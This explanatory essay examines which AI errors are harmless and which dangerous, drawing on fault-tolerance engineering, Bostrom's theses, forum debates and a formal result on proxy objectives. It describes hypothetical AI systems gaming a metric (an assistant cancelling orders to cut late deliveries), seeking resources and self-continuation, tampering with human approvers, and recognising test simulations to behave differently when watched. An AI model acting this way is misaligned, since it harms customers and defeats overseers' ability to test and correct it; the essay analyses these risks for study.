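# Which errors in an AI system are dangerous and which are harmless

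## Kinds of error and what makes one dangerous

Errors in AI systems range from crashes and gibberish to wrong answers and the competent pursuit of a goal that nobody wanted. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, disagree about how many of these errors could lead to catastrophe. Some think only a narrow class could, so the near-certainty of bugs in a complex system isn't by itself a reason to expect disaster. Others answer that ordinary defects can do great harm wherever people give software real responsibility. Participants in a 2015 forum exchange debated this directly, but much of the earlier work they built on comes from engineers who build computers that must not fail.

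A wholesaler might use an AI assistant to forecast demand, buy stock, book lorries and write to customers. Suppose its makers trained it to reduce the number of late deliveries. The assistant could crash, leaving orders to pile up until somebody restarts it. It could print an endless string of ones instead of the delivery schedule. It could also correctly predict which orders are likely to arrive late and cancel them the day before they are due. Its forecasts would be excellent, its messages to customers would be polite, and late deliveries would fall to almost nothing, but people in remote towns would get no goods.

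The crash and the string of ones are capability errors, which make a system worse at carrying out tasks, whatever the task. The ones are also degenerate output, meaning output with no useful content. The cancellations come from a goal error, meaning that the system steers towards the wrong outcome with its ability to reach that outcome intact. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably brings about, and the term doesn't imply an inner wish.

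*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper on trained systems that keep their skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal, offers a way to tell goal errors from capability failures. An error is a goal error if the system has the abilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. If the abilities are missing, the error is a capability failure. The wholesaler's assistant meets the test for a goal error, since a system that can predict which lorries will run late could also rebook them. The test is less precise than it looks, though, because defining a capability in a neural network, the kind of trained program behind most current AI, is "quite challenging", according to the paper.

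A single software fault (a defect in code, configuration or hardware) can cause either kind of error. Suppose a programmer types the wrong column name in one line. If that line makes the forecasting component read postcodes as stock levels, the forecasts will be useless. If the line is in the program that scores the assistant during training, and makes it count cancelled orders as completed ones, training will produce an assistant that is skilled at getting orders cancelled. A reviewer could miss the mistake in either case.

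*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes a similar point with a satellite navigation unit. A driver who enters the wrong address gets good directions to the wrong place, while someone who wires the unit incorrectly will probably get no directions at all. This rule of thumb is useful, but it probably works less well for neural networks, because training sets their skills and goal together and the goal isn't stored separately. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a case where the categories overlap, in agents that propose their own targets and then plan towards them. An agent that is bad at judging whether a target is reachable has a capability error, but that error also leads it to favour targets it should have rejected.

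### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who work on dependable computing have a stricter vocabulary. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of the error. In the wholesaler's case the wrong column name is a fault, which lies dormant until the program runs that line. The false stock figure in memory is an error. The failure comes when an absurd order reaches a supplier. (AI researchers use "error" more loosely, for anything a system gets wrong, and "capability error" and "goal error" follow the looser usage.)

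Many errors never affect the system's output. The program may overwrite an incorrect value before using it, or a duplicate component may catch it. But a failure in one component acts as a fault in the larger system, which can then fail too. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to how much harm to expect, even without considering the kind of harm.

In this scheme, a goal error most resembles a specification fault. Avizienis and colleagues measure failure against what a system is for, which the written specification may describe badly. A system can then comply fully with its specification and still fail. People may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one. The wholesaler's manager, for example, might well deny that the system had failed, because the company's punctuality figures were the best in its history.

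### Parts that stop and parts that keep going

How a failed part behaves strongly affects everything connected to it. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes the convenient case, in which a processor halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. Other processors can then pick up its work, and one spare is enough to survive one failure.

Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, wrote that most real processors "are not even good approximations" of fail-stop processors, which halt when they fail, and designed a substitute. To survive up to *k* failures, *k* + 1 processors run the same program while 2*k* + 1 processes on separate machines keep copies of its stored data. Each time the program writes a result, the storage processes compare the *k* + 1 requests and order a halt if the requests don't match. Surviving one failure takes two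 machines to compute and three to store, and a second failure can defeat the arrangement. Engineers therefore have to build in even the harmless way of failing, and doing so takes extra machines.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers a faulty part that keeps running and sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper illustrates the problem with a story about generals who surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, though some of them are traitors who may do anything.

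With three generals, one traitor is enough to prevent a solution. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to obey the commander, in case the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor and told Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 2 has to obey for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, unless the messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. Without such signatures, a system needs at least four computers to tolerate one faulty one. Engineers now use "Byzantine failure" for faulty behaviour that looks different to different observers, and often for arbitrary misbehaviour of any kind.

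By then, some engineers had stopped trying to predict how a part would fail. The 1978 paper *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* rejected the old assumption that a faulty line sticks at one or zero, because newer chips could fail in complex and subtle ways, and presented a design that assumes nothing about failure modes.

Lamport and colleagues distinguish two ways a processor might forge a signature, and the distinction is useful for thinking about AI. If the processor malfunctions at random, a simple arithmetic code is enough protection. With *P* possible signatures, the chance of producing the right one by accident is about 1/*P*, or one in 4.3 billion if *P* is 2³². If the processor works properly but someone is using it to cause disruption, the designer needs cryptography. A goal error in a capable system is closer to the second case, even without a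 human saboteur. Nothing in the machinery is broken, and a safeguard that would stop random noise may not stop a system that searches for ways around it.

Voting among copies doesn't help much either, because ten copies of the wholesaler's assistant would all vote to cancel the order. Avizienis and colleagues note that identical channels protect against hardware that fails independently, but a reproducible design fault calls for separately designed channels.

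### Ability, goals and resources

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a highly intelligent system might not correct a wrong goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve any end, including counting grains of sand. One objection is that a very intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and act accordingly. Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an agent that wanted to be stupid, and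 could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, not how likely a particular way of building AI is to produce a bad goal.

Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, explains why an odd but innocent-sounding goal might still threaten people. Agents with quite different final goals are likely to share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goal unchanged and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. Even an agent told to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check the count again and again, provided it gave up nothing it valued by doing so. The argument requires only that an agent have a use for more matter and energy, not an urge to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker therefore seems to miss it when he objects, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence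 12*, that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Objections to the argument's scope are stronger. Bostrom has in mind mainly a superintelligence, an agent far beyond human reasoning ability, and he accepts that agents that can't expand easily, or that have rivals of similar power, may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. *Superintelligence 12* adds that an agent has reason to invest less in expansion if it has a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to fulfil.

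### Benign and malignant failures

According to the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode*, Bostrom calls a failure malignant if it ends in existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He calls other failures benign, however expensive. The AAS, a planned replacement for ageing American air traffic control systems, wasted $1.5 billion without producing a working system, but it was benign by this standard because the country survived and could try again.

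Malignant failures have two features in Bostrom's account. Nobody gets a second try, and the project must already have succeeded enough to build an agent of unprecedented competence. Capability errors therefore tend to keep a system out of the malignant category, because an AI that babbles or crashes isn't competent enough to take over anything. Developers can see and repair the errors that stop a system from working, and each benign failure helps them do it. Errors that leave performance intact are easier to miss, so they may be overrepresented among the ones that remain once the system has become powerful.

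John Danaher, in a 2014 essay for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), reconstructs Bostrom's view that even a minor error in specifying the goal of a sufficiently powerful AI could be dangerous. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin. Danaher also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a goal system that is 90% right to a telephone number with nine correct digits out of ten, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted. The analogy assumes that a small error in an AI's values matters as much as a wrong digit in a phone number, which a critic would deny. Danaher isn't sure what to make of the more far-fetched scenarios, and leaves open whether they become probable once an AI is advanced enough.

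The benign category is also very wide. Avizienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when its harm exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude, a far lower threshold than Bostrom's. A flight computer could meet it by producing erratic output for a few seconds, with no error in its goals. Google DeepMind defines mistakes as harmful outputs whose consequences the system did not know about, so a mistake can also cause grave harm without a wrong goal.

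### Four questions to ask of any error

Avizienis and colleagues sort failures by domain (wrong content or wrong timing), detectability, consistency between users, and consequences. Detectability and consequences apply well to AI. The scheme is less useful for systems that stay skilful while failing, and four questions cover AI errors better.

**Does ability survive the error?** The wholesaler's assistant can do nothing after the crash but keeps all its abilities after the goal error. Many errors will damage some skills and not others, and then it matters whether the remaining skills are enough to cause the harm in question.

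Errors that consistently push in one direction are usually more dangerous than random ones. If the assistant misjudges each of 10,000 orders by one crate, up or down at random, the total will typically be out by about 100 crates, because random errors partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. If it always errs upwards, the total will be out by 10,000. This cancelling doesn't help when a single action does irreversible damage.

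An error is more dangerous if nobody notices it before the harm becomes irreversible, and for some systems that point may come very early. People notice a blank screen within minutes, but the cancellations could continue for months because the figure the manager watches keeps improving. Random faults can also be hard to catch. According to Avizienis and colleagues, most of those left in large software depend on rare combinations of conditions that are difficult to reproduce. A goal error may stay hidden behind a good record because, as Bostrom points out, an agent might cooperate with people only while cooperation serves its final goal.

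How dangerous an error is depends partly on what the system can affect. Avizienis, in a separate paper on fault-tolerant design, observed that the more good computing systems can do, the more harm they can cause when they fail. The same goal error matters little in a program that only drafts schedules for a clerk to approve, and much more in one that can sign contracts. A system's reach can also grow over time, because people give more control to systems that seem to work. They wouldn't give more control to an assistant that prints strings of ones, but they might soon let one that has cut late deliveries to almost nothing run the whole supply chain.

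## The dispute over whether a wrong design is likely to be a dangerous one

In 2015, readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk, debated whether bugs make disaster likely. They did so in the comments on Richard Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay that attacked the best-known disaster scenarios. One reader thought the number of ways to get an AI wrong was enough to make disaster likely. Another answered that many of those errors would harm nobody.

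### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, had already presented the main argument at an academic symposium. He criticised stories in which a well-meant instruction ends in disaster. In one, an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous dopamine drip. In another, which comes from Yudkowsky, an AI that learned to value smiling faces covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Loosemore argued that such a machine would have to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet make a mistake that would lead us to question a human planner's sanity. Bill Hibbard, who debated the smiley-face example with Yudkowsky, made the same objection in 2006, saying that an AI able to control the galaxy should be able to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

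Loosemore then tries to show that the combination is incoherent as well as odd. A machine that clever would know that many of its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that new evidence can overturn old conclusions, and that it often has to cut a search short. It would therefore know that its reasoning is sometimes wrong. Yet in the story the programmers tell it that the drip plan is the product of a design error, and it goes ahead anyway. That makes sense only if the machine treats its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The machine's design would then be contradictory, because the machine would know it is fallible but have to act as though it isn't.

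The later essay adds that if the machine ignored plain evidence of its own error when it planned the drip, it probably ignored such evidence on other occasions too. A machine with that habit would have reasoned badly throughout its development, and Loosemore asks how it could ever have become superintelligent. He is in effect claiming that this goal error would always bring capability errors that keep the machine weak.

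Loosemore also proposes a safeguard, "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had considered something similar and worried that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to consult people before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. He thinks Yudkowsky has assumed, without saying so, that efficiency outranks every other instruction, when a designer could just as easily give it a low priority.

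This works against the story as told, but it assumes the machine interprets "consult people first" as an English speaker would. If the builders implemented the check as an approval score that the machine has to raise, the machine could satisfy it by tampering with the people who give the score. A commenter raised a related worry that an AI's concept of "giving people a choice" might match the human one in every tested example but differ elsewhere. Loosemore replied that manipulation overlaps so heavily with deception and harm that a well-built system would class it as force even if nobody had listed it.

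His confidence came from the kind of system he had in mind. He blamed the scenarios on what he called Canonical Logical AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements and picks actions by calculating a single number for how desirable each outcome is. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which a very large number of small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No one element would hold the goal, so no one slip could ruin it. Loosemore pointed out that there were no working general intelligences of the logical kind and about seven billion of the other kind, namely people. (A commenter retorted that some of the seven billion commit murder.)

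Today's neural networks are more like his swarm than like the logical machine, since their individual units seldom have a clear meaning and their behaviour depends on many small influences at once. But developers train them to raise or lower an explicit score, so there is again a single target that somebody can get wrong. The move away from logic-based designs therefore doesn't settle the argument in his favour. His confidence also slipped a little between versions. In the symposium paper he wrote that a badly designed system "would immediately detect" the contradiction and make itself safe, but in the later essay he wrote that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

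### Knowing what people meant

Defenders of the scenarios reply that the machine may understand perfectly well what people meant. *Superintelligence 12*, summarising Bostrom, describes an AI whose goal is to make people smile. If it were smart enough, it would know what its makers wanted, but it would still pursue smiles because its goal was never to do what they meant.

The wholesaler's assistant shows how this removes the contradiction. Suppose it can predict that the manager would be horrified to learn why late deliveries have fallen. Suppose it also treats every forecast as uncertain and revises it when new evidence arrives. It still has no reason to stop cancelling orders, because its training rewarded a low count of late deliveries and cancelling orders lowers the count. It treats the manager's horror as a fact like any other, which affects its plan only if the manager might find out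 and interfere. The assistant can doubt all of its beliefs without doubting its goal, since a goal isn't a belief that evidence could show to be false.

Builders can't easily solve the problem by telling the machine to do what they mean. They have to build this instruction into an early version, which may be too crude to interpret it, when they have only a rough idea of how to specify it. A much more advanced version could explain exactly what they should have written, but it would need an existing reason to adopt the correction, and whether it had one would depend on the early version. An early system with the reliable goal of following its builders' intentions would solve the problem, but telling the machine to do what they mean doesn't give them a way to build one.

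The reply also weakens Loosemore's claim that a machine with such a fault could never have become clever. If a machine adds wrongly, its budgets will be wrong and its bridges will fall down, so anybody trying to improve it will constantly run into the fault. Counting cancelled orders as completed ones doesn't cause bad predictions in the same way, and a machine with that fault can get better at forecasting, planning and writing for years without the fault getting in the way. Loosemore treats the drip plan as a failure of reasoning, which should show up everywhere, when it could be good reasoning towards a bad end.

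What the reply establishes, though, is that a system could be clever and misdirected. It doesn't say how often people who set out to build a helpful system would end up with that one, and a participant in an earlier debate on the same forum, in 2013, had attacked at exactly this point. The critic compared narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task, with general AI as the scenarios describe it:

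| | Narrow AI | General AI in the scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes it fail | Something in it breaks | Its encoding of human values is imperfect |
| What failure looks like | It crashes, freezes or halts | Everything works superbly, except that it destroys what people value |
| What happens if people limit its time or resources | It works within the limits | It removes or bypasses the limits |

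The comparison is meant to make the right-hand column look absurd. Ordinary software usually damages its own functioning when it fails, so the critic asks why this one kind of software should fail in the one way that leaves everything else working. The question is fair, but one of his own examples supports his case less well. He says a self-driving car that fails will usually stop or crash. A crash can kill people, so a failure that damages the car's own functioning may still harm the people inside.

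The critic went on to argue that builders capable of making a superhuman system would also be capable of preventing the fatal error. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Preventing errors is one of the abilities that builders try to give a system.
2. A system no better than humans at preventing errors couldn't threaten humanity's existence.
3. People can't build a system that surpasses them at this unless they first become much better at preventing errors themselves.
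4. People who had become that good wouldn't make an error that led to extinction.

Step 3 is doubtful. Programmers have built chess programs that play far better than they do by setting up a search or training process that finds moves they would have missed. A training process can therefore produce a skill that none of the people running it have. Step 4 is weak because it treats preventing errors as a single skill. Someone can be excellent at finding bugs that crash a program and poor at noticing that "no late deliveries" is a bad goal. Events also correct a system that predicts badly, but one that predicts well and pursues the wrong goal gets corrected only if somebody examines that goal.

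A better argument in the same debate was based on trends. Each generation of software has been better than the last at understanding and doing what people mean, and nobody expects the next generation to reverse this. The critic asked at which point software would become both superhumanly good at understanding people and catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing what they want. Opponents answered that existing software has no concern for anybody's wishes, so there was no trend of increasing concern to extend. That answer was easier to give in 2013 than it is now. Language models handle vague requests far better than the software of that time, and in everyday use they mostly do what the person meant as well as understanding it, which counts in the critic's favour. But the trend comes from systems that people could watch and correct, so it is weaker evidence about a system that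 would lose nothing by ignoring people.

### More wrong answers than right ones

The exchange under Loosemore's essay began when one commenter claimed that no choice of architecture could avoid the problem. The commenter argued that it is easier to be wrong than right, so an AI that does the wrong thing needs less complexity than one that does the right thing. The commenter added that there are infinitely more wrong answers than right ones, and that safety constraints can reduce the problem but not remove it.

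A second commenter accepted the premise but denied that it made a dangerous AI likely. The commenter argued that crashing or printing an infinite string of ones is wrong behavior but completely harmless. To be dangerous, an AI has to be wrong in a way that lets it keep doing very complicated things. Most bugs degrade a system, and it's hard to see why a degraded system would produce a sophisticated error. A bug that left all the complicated machinery intact and changed only its purpose would be unusual. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published some of the scenarios Loosemore attacked, was claiming that dangerous AI was *likely* without work like its own, so showing that it was possible wasn't enough.

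The first commenter then argued that the fault might lie in the question people asked rather than in the system. Both sides agreed that it would be absurd for an AI that only answers questions to start covering the universe in smiley faces on its own. But if asked how to make everybody happy, it might return a plan that answers the question as worded and has a flaw few people would notice. The second commenter replied that a question-answering machine is safer than one that acts, because people can check an answer before acting on it, but conceded that some flaws might stay hidden until the damage was done.

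This argument explains where goal errors come from better than the count of wrong answers did. The mathematician George Dantzig once used a computer to find himself an ideal weight-loss diet, and it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. The computer had found an excellent solution to the problem Dantzig wrote down, but that problem differed from the one he had. The case also supports the other side, because a person checked the diet before anyone followed it.

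*Superintelligence 12* explains why errors of this sort leave the rest of the system working. Engineers build systems in layers, so that people can use the top layer without knowing how the lower ones work. In its satellite navigation example, a wrong address enters at the top, and the layers below correctly carry out the wrong request. Crossed wires are an error at the bottom, and they disrupt everything that depends on them. The level at which an error enters is therefore a clue to whether the system will be useless or misdirected.

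The phrase "an unlikely kind of bug" is accurate for random changes to a program's machinery, since very few of them will leave it working well towards a new goal. But many errors in the instruction, the scoring rule or the examples of good behaviour will do so. Even a tiny error can have this effect if it falls in the right place. A reversed sign in the training of a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, left it writing fluently while training pushed it towards the text that people rated worst. Judging how likely a misdirected system is would require knowing what share of builders' errors affect the goal they give it, and neither commenter offered an estimate.

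### What a count of designs can show

Even if there are infinitely many wrong answers, it doesn't follow that a wrong design is likely to be dangerous. There are also infinitely many wrong designs that are harmless, such as a program that prints the digit 1 once and stops, a program that prints it twice and stops, and so on for every whole number. The list of dangerous designs is infinite too, since it includes machines whose goal is to fill the world with paperclips one millimetre long, two millimetres long, and so on. Counting the designs on each list can't show which kind is more likely, because nobody picks designs at random.

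The chance that a wrong design is dangerous depends on how likely builders are to produce each design. It is the total probability of the dangerous wrong designs divided by the total probability of all the wrong ones. Counting designs gives the same answer only if every design is equally likely, which isn't true of real software. Nearly every possible string of characters fails to run as a program, yet the programs people use mostly work because people write them on purpose and then debug them.

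Critics of counting arguments have a clearer example from machine learning. Suppose a neural network learns to sort photographs into cats and dogs, gets every training photograph right, and is then given 100 new ones from the same collection. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways of labelling the new photographs, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and all of them are consistent with a perfect training record. Only about 1.9 × 10¹³ of them get at least 90 photographs right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network's chance of doing that well would be about one in 65 quadrillion, yet networks routinely do that well. The count is correct, but the forecast is badly wrong because training makes some rules much more likely than others.

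A defender can repair the argument by counting settings of the network's internal numbers instead of labellings. Training adjusts these numbers rather than choosing among labellings directly, and some rules correspond to far more settings than others. If a million settings produce one rule and ten produce another, a blind search will land on the first rule 100,000 times as often. Simple, regular rules may have far more settings than irregular ones, which would help explain why the cat and dog network succeeds. The repaired argument is more credible, but its defender would have to show that the settings which make a network pursue a wrong goal outnumber those which make it pursue the intended one, or that training finds them more easily.

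The photograph example shows that a network can extend a pattern in its training data to similar cases, but not that training finds the goal people wanted. The wholesaler's assistant also extended a pattern when it learned that cancelled orders are never late, and this held for every new order it met. If the intended rule and the harmful rule fit the training record equally well, success on new cases from the same source is no evidence for either.

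A related mistake concerns Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that arguments for the thesis aim to show something very weak, that hardly any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically inconsistent or physically impossible. But many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which makes the thesis seem to imply that a well-behaved AI is extremely unlikely. The weak claim rebuts the view that an intelligent machine must be kind, but it has no bearing on how often builders would produce one that isn't.

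People who aren't worried may have different reasons, too. In a discussion on Econlib (2016), a commenter asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of three views he held about a paperclip maximiser, an AI that cares only about making paperclips. The first was that such a machine isn't "un-nice" enough to be dangerous, even if it is smarter than people. The second was that it would be harmless at about human intelligence and wouldn't get much smarter. The third was that nobody is likely to build anything so un-nice unless a government does it on purpose. These views concern how much harm a given goal does, how capable the system becomes and how probable the goal is, and evidence on one question won't settle the others.

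Forum participants have also compared building an advanced AI to a dart game in which hitting the inner bullseye wins a fortune, hitting the ring around it kills everybody, and hitting the rest of the board does nothing. Suppose the board has a radius of 20 centimetres, the inner bullseye has a radius of 1 centimetre, and the deadly ring extends from there to 2 centimetres from the centre. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the ring covers only 0.75% of the board. A beginner whose darts land at random on the board will nearly always hit the harmless part. A good player whose darts land at random within 2 centimetres of the centre will hit the ring three times out of four. An expert who always hits the inner bullseye is safe.

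In the dartboard game, a good player is in far more danger than a beginner using the same board. This shows how "most wrong designs are harmless" can be true of all possible designs and false of the ones that competent people build. But the game assumes that the deadly region surrounds the good one, so that a near miss is the worst kind of miss. People who doubt the danger expect a near miss to produce a slightly disappointing assistant, and the game can't show that they are wrong because it assumes the point they dispute.

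### What testing leaves behind

*Superintelligence 12* suggests research into whether an AI that people design wrongly would probably still work well enough to take over the world. One argument that it would is that testing removes the faults that stop a system from working but may leave the ones that misdirect it.

In a hypothetical system with 1,000 possible faults, 980 would disable it and 20, or 2%, would misdirect it. Tests catch 99% of the disabling faults and 50% of the misdirecting ones. That leaves an average of 9.8 disabling faults and 10 misdirecting ones, so about half of the remaining faults are misdirecting. In general, if tests catch a fraction *c* of disabling faults and a fraction *m* of misdirecting ones, the odds that a remaining fault is a misdirecting one equal the original odds multiplied by (1 − *m*) / (1 − *c*). Here the original odds are 20 to 980, and the multiplier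 is 0.5 divided by 0.01, or 50.

If tests catch 99% of both kinds of fault, the multiplier is 1 and the share stays at 2%. The argument therefore depends entirely on the difference between the two detection rates. If tests were better at finding misdirecting faults than disabling ones, the share would fall below 2%.

The share can mislead, though. In the first case testing halved the number of misdirecting faults, which seems like an improvement. A better measure is the chance that the system runs and is misdirected, because a misdirecting fault can't do much in a system that won't start. Suppose each of the 1,000 faults independently has a 1% chance of getting into the first version, and a single disabling fault stops the system.

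| | Misdirecting share of faults | Chance that the system runs and is misdirected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before testing | 2% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Tests catch 99% of disabling and 50% of misdirecting faults | about 51% | about 1 in 12 |
| Tests catch 99% of both kinds | 2% | about 1 in 550 |

Before testing, the system has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of running, so its misdirecting faults hardly matter. After testing, it runs about nine times out of ten, and any remaining misdirecting faults can take effect. This happens even in the last row, where testing removes both kinds of fault equally well and the share stays the same. Getting a system to work is therefore enough to expose its misdirecting faults, even if the tests are unbiased.

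None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe, since a misdirecting fault might only make an assistant write emails that are slightly too long. The example also leaves out faults that damage a system without disabling it, which are probably the majority in real software. Developers can't respond by testing less, because a system that doesn't run is useless. The example does show that the second commenter's point about crashes, though correct for a random bug in an untested program, offers little reassurance about a program that has already passed its tests.

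### How often tests catch a wrong goal

The 99% and 50% are invented, and real numbers are hard to get. Detection rates are easier to estimate for disabling faults, because developers eventually notice crashes and can count them. But the faults left in large, mature software tend to be hard to find, so 99% may be too high for some systems. The rate for goal errors is harder to estimate, because it is the number of errors found divided by the number present, and nobody knows how many are present.

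Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish, and testers can adapt their method. Suppose two teams test the same system independently. Each finds 10 goal errors, and 4 of them appear on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all the errors, so the total is probably about 25. The teams found 16 different errors between them, which leaves about 9 undiscovered. This estimate assumes that all the errors are about equally easy to find. If some are very hard for both teams to find, the true total is higher than 25, and those are the errors that matter most. Researchers could instead plant goal errors deliberately and see how many the testers find. They would then know how many there were to find, although a planted error may be easier to detect than an accidental one.

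The detection rate also depends on what the tests measure. If the wholesaler tests its assistant by counting late deliveries, the assistant will pass however often the test is repeated, because the test uses the same faulty measure as the training. If somebody telephones twenty customers in remote towns, the fault will be obvious within hours.

Much of the older dispute is about this rate. In the passage Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky describes an AI that "appears to work fine during development" and becomes catastrophic only once it is smarter than its programmers. This implies that tests will catch almost none of the worst goal errors. The critics in 2013 argued instead that a system that sought resources would start to interfere with its makers' plans long before it was clever enough to hide what it was doing, so its makers would notice in time. Both could be right about different errors.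 Tests will tend to remove goal errors that show while the system is weak, leaving those that appear only when it gains some new ability or opportunity. A long record of good behaviour in testing can't rule out these remaining errors.

A reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggested that developers could safely give a system that opportunity in a simulation, and another proposed nesting simulations inside one another so that the system could never be sure it had reached the real world. A third thought an advanced AI would quickly recognize a simulation, because the reflections between two real mirrors go on and on, whereas a simulated mirror stops tracing the light after a fixed number of bounces. Somebody then objected that the AI would notice this only if it already knew how real mirrors behave. In an older thread on the forum, one participant objected that it seemed hard to let out enough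 information to show whether the system is safe without letting out anything dangerous. A supporter of testing answered that developers could restore the system to its original state between tests, so that it would struggle to link its actions to their consequences. These ideas and objections are sensible, but nobody in those discussions measured anything.

### Errors without a wrong goal

If goal errors are the ones that survive testing, there is a reasonable case for concentrating on them and leaving the rest to ordinary engineering. Google DeepMind did something close to this in 2025, when it set aside the unforeseen harms that it calls mistakes. A system that causes harm through ignorance isn't trying to get around its safeguards, so a second check by a person or another program has a good chance of catching the problem. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce such errors, because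 customers complain about them, and more capable systems should make fewer of them.

Google DeepMind conceded that mistakes do more harm when an agent makes them. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps by itself instead of handing each result to a person. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant has no goal error but makes one seriously wrong decision in every 10,000. If it drafts 50 orders a day for a clerk to approve, it will make such a decision about once every 200 days, and the clerk may well stop it. If the company lets it place 20,000 orders a day unsupervised, it will make about two such decisions a day, with nobody to stop them. Even if the assistant became ten times more accurate, it would still make a serious error about every five days.

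## Mathematical results on when a wrong objective leads to catastrophe

If an assistant has the wrong goal, making it more accurate may only make it more dangerous, because a better planner gets closer to an outcome nobody wanted. Several researchers have tried to prove when a wrong objective leads to catastrophe. Their answers depend on what the objective leaves out, how its errors are distributed and how hard the system pursues it.

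### How much a designer would have to specify

The broadest result comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies what it calls consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but it also leaves the agent free to choose any method.

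In their model, the designer's true preferences give every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write all of this down, so the agent gets a proxy objective. The agent learns how its environment works and then picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two ignorant agents. The first knows nothing about the world or about what people want, like a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. They call the best average result from such behaviour the *contemporary value*, which is roughly how things stand before anyone deploys an AI. The second agent knows exactly how the world works but pursues an objective unrelated to what people want, so it might change the world beyond recognition. They call the best average result from this behaviour the *primordial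 value* and expect it to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They set a safety threshold between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic.

This is a much looser standard than Bostrom's. If the threshold is just below the contemporary value, a mildly disappointing result counts as a catastrophe. Results far worse than the primordial value are also possible. An agent whose objective had a reversed sign, like the one in the GPT-2 training run, would work against what people want.

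In simplified notation, with *R* for the true preferences and *P* for the proxy, the main theorem states that performance can reach the safety threshold only if

*I*(*R*; *P*) ≥ *D*(*T* ‖ *B*) / *a*

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true preferences. Any fixed-length message from which the agent could build the proxy must be at least that long. On the right, *T* is the safety threshold and *B* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. *D* measures how far apart they are:

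*D*(*T* ‖ *B*) = *T* log₂(*T*/*B*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *B*))

Finally, *a* is the highest attainability of any outcome, where attainability is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. In words, if the proxy carries too little information about what people want, a fully capable agent that pursues it will on average perform catastrophically.

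A simple case from Marklund and colleagues helps explain the division by *a*. Every outcome is either safe (value 1) or unsafe (value 0). Suppose that one in 100 is safe and one in 1,000 is attainable. If the designer names only one safe outcome, the agent probably can't reach it and will choose whichever attainable outcome the proxy ranks highest. Now suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which is attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy needs to rank a safe outcome first in every group. Getting this right half the time takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or about 2,300 bits altogether.

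That is only a short paragraph of text. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be far larger, and give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. In this example, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of safe outcomes.

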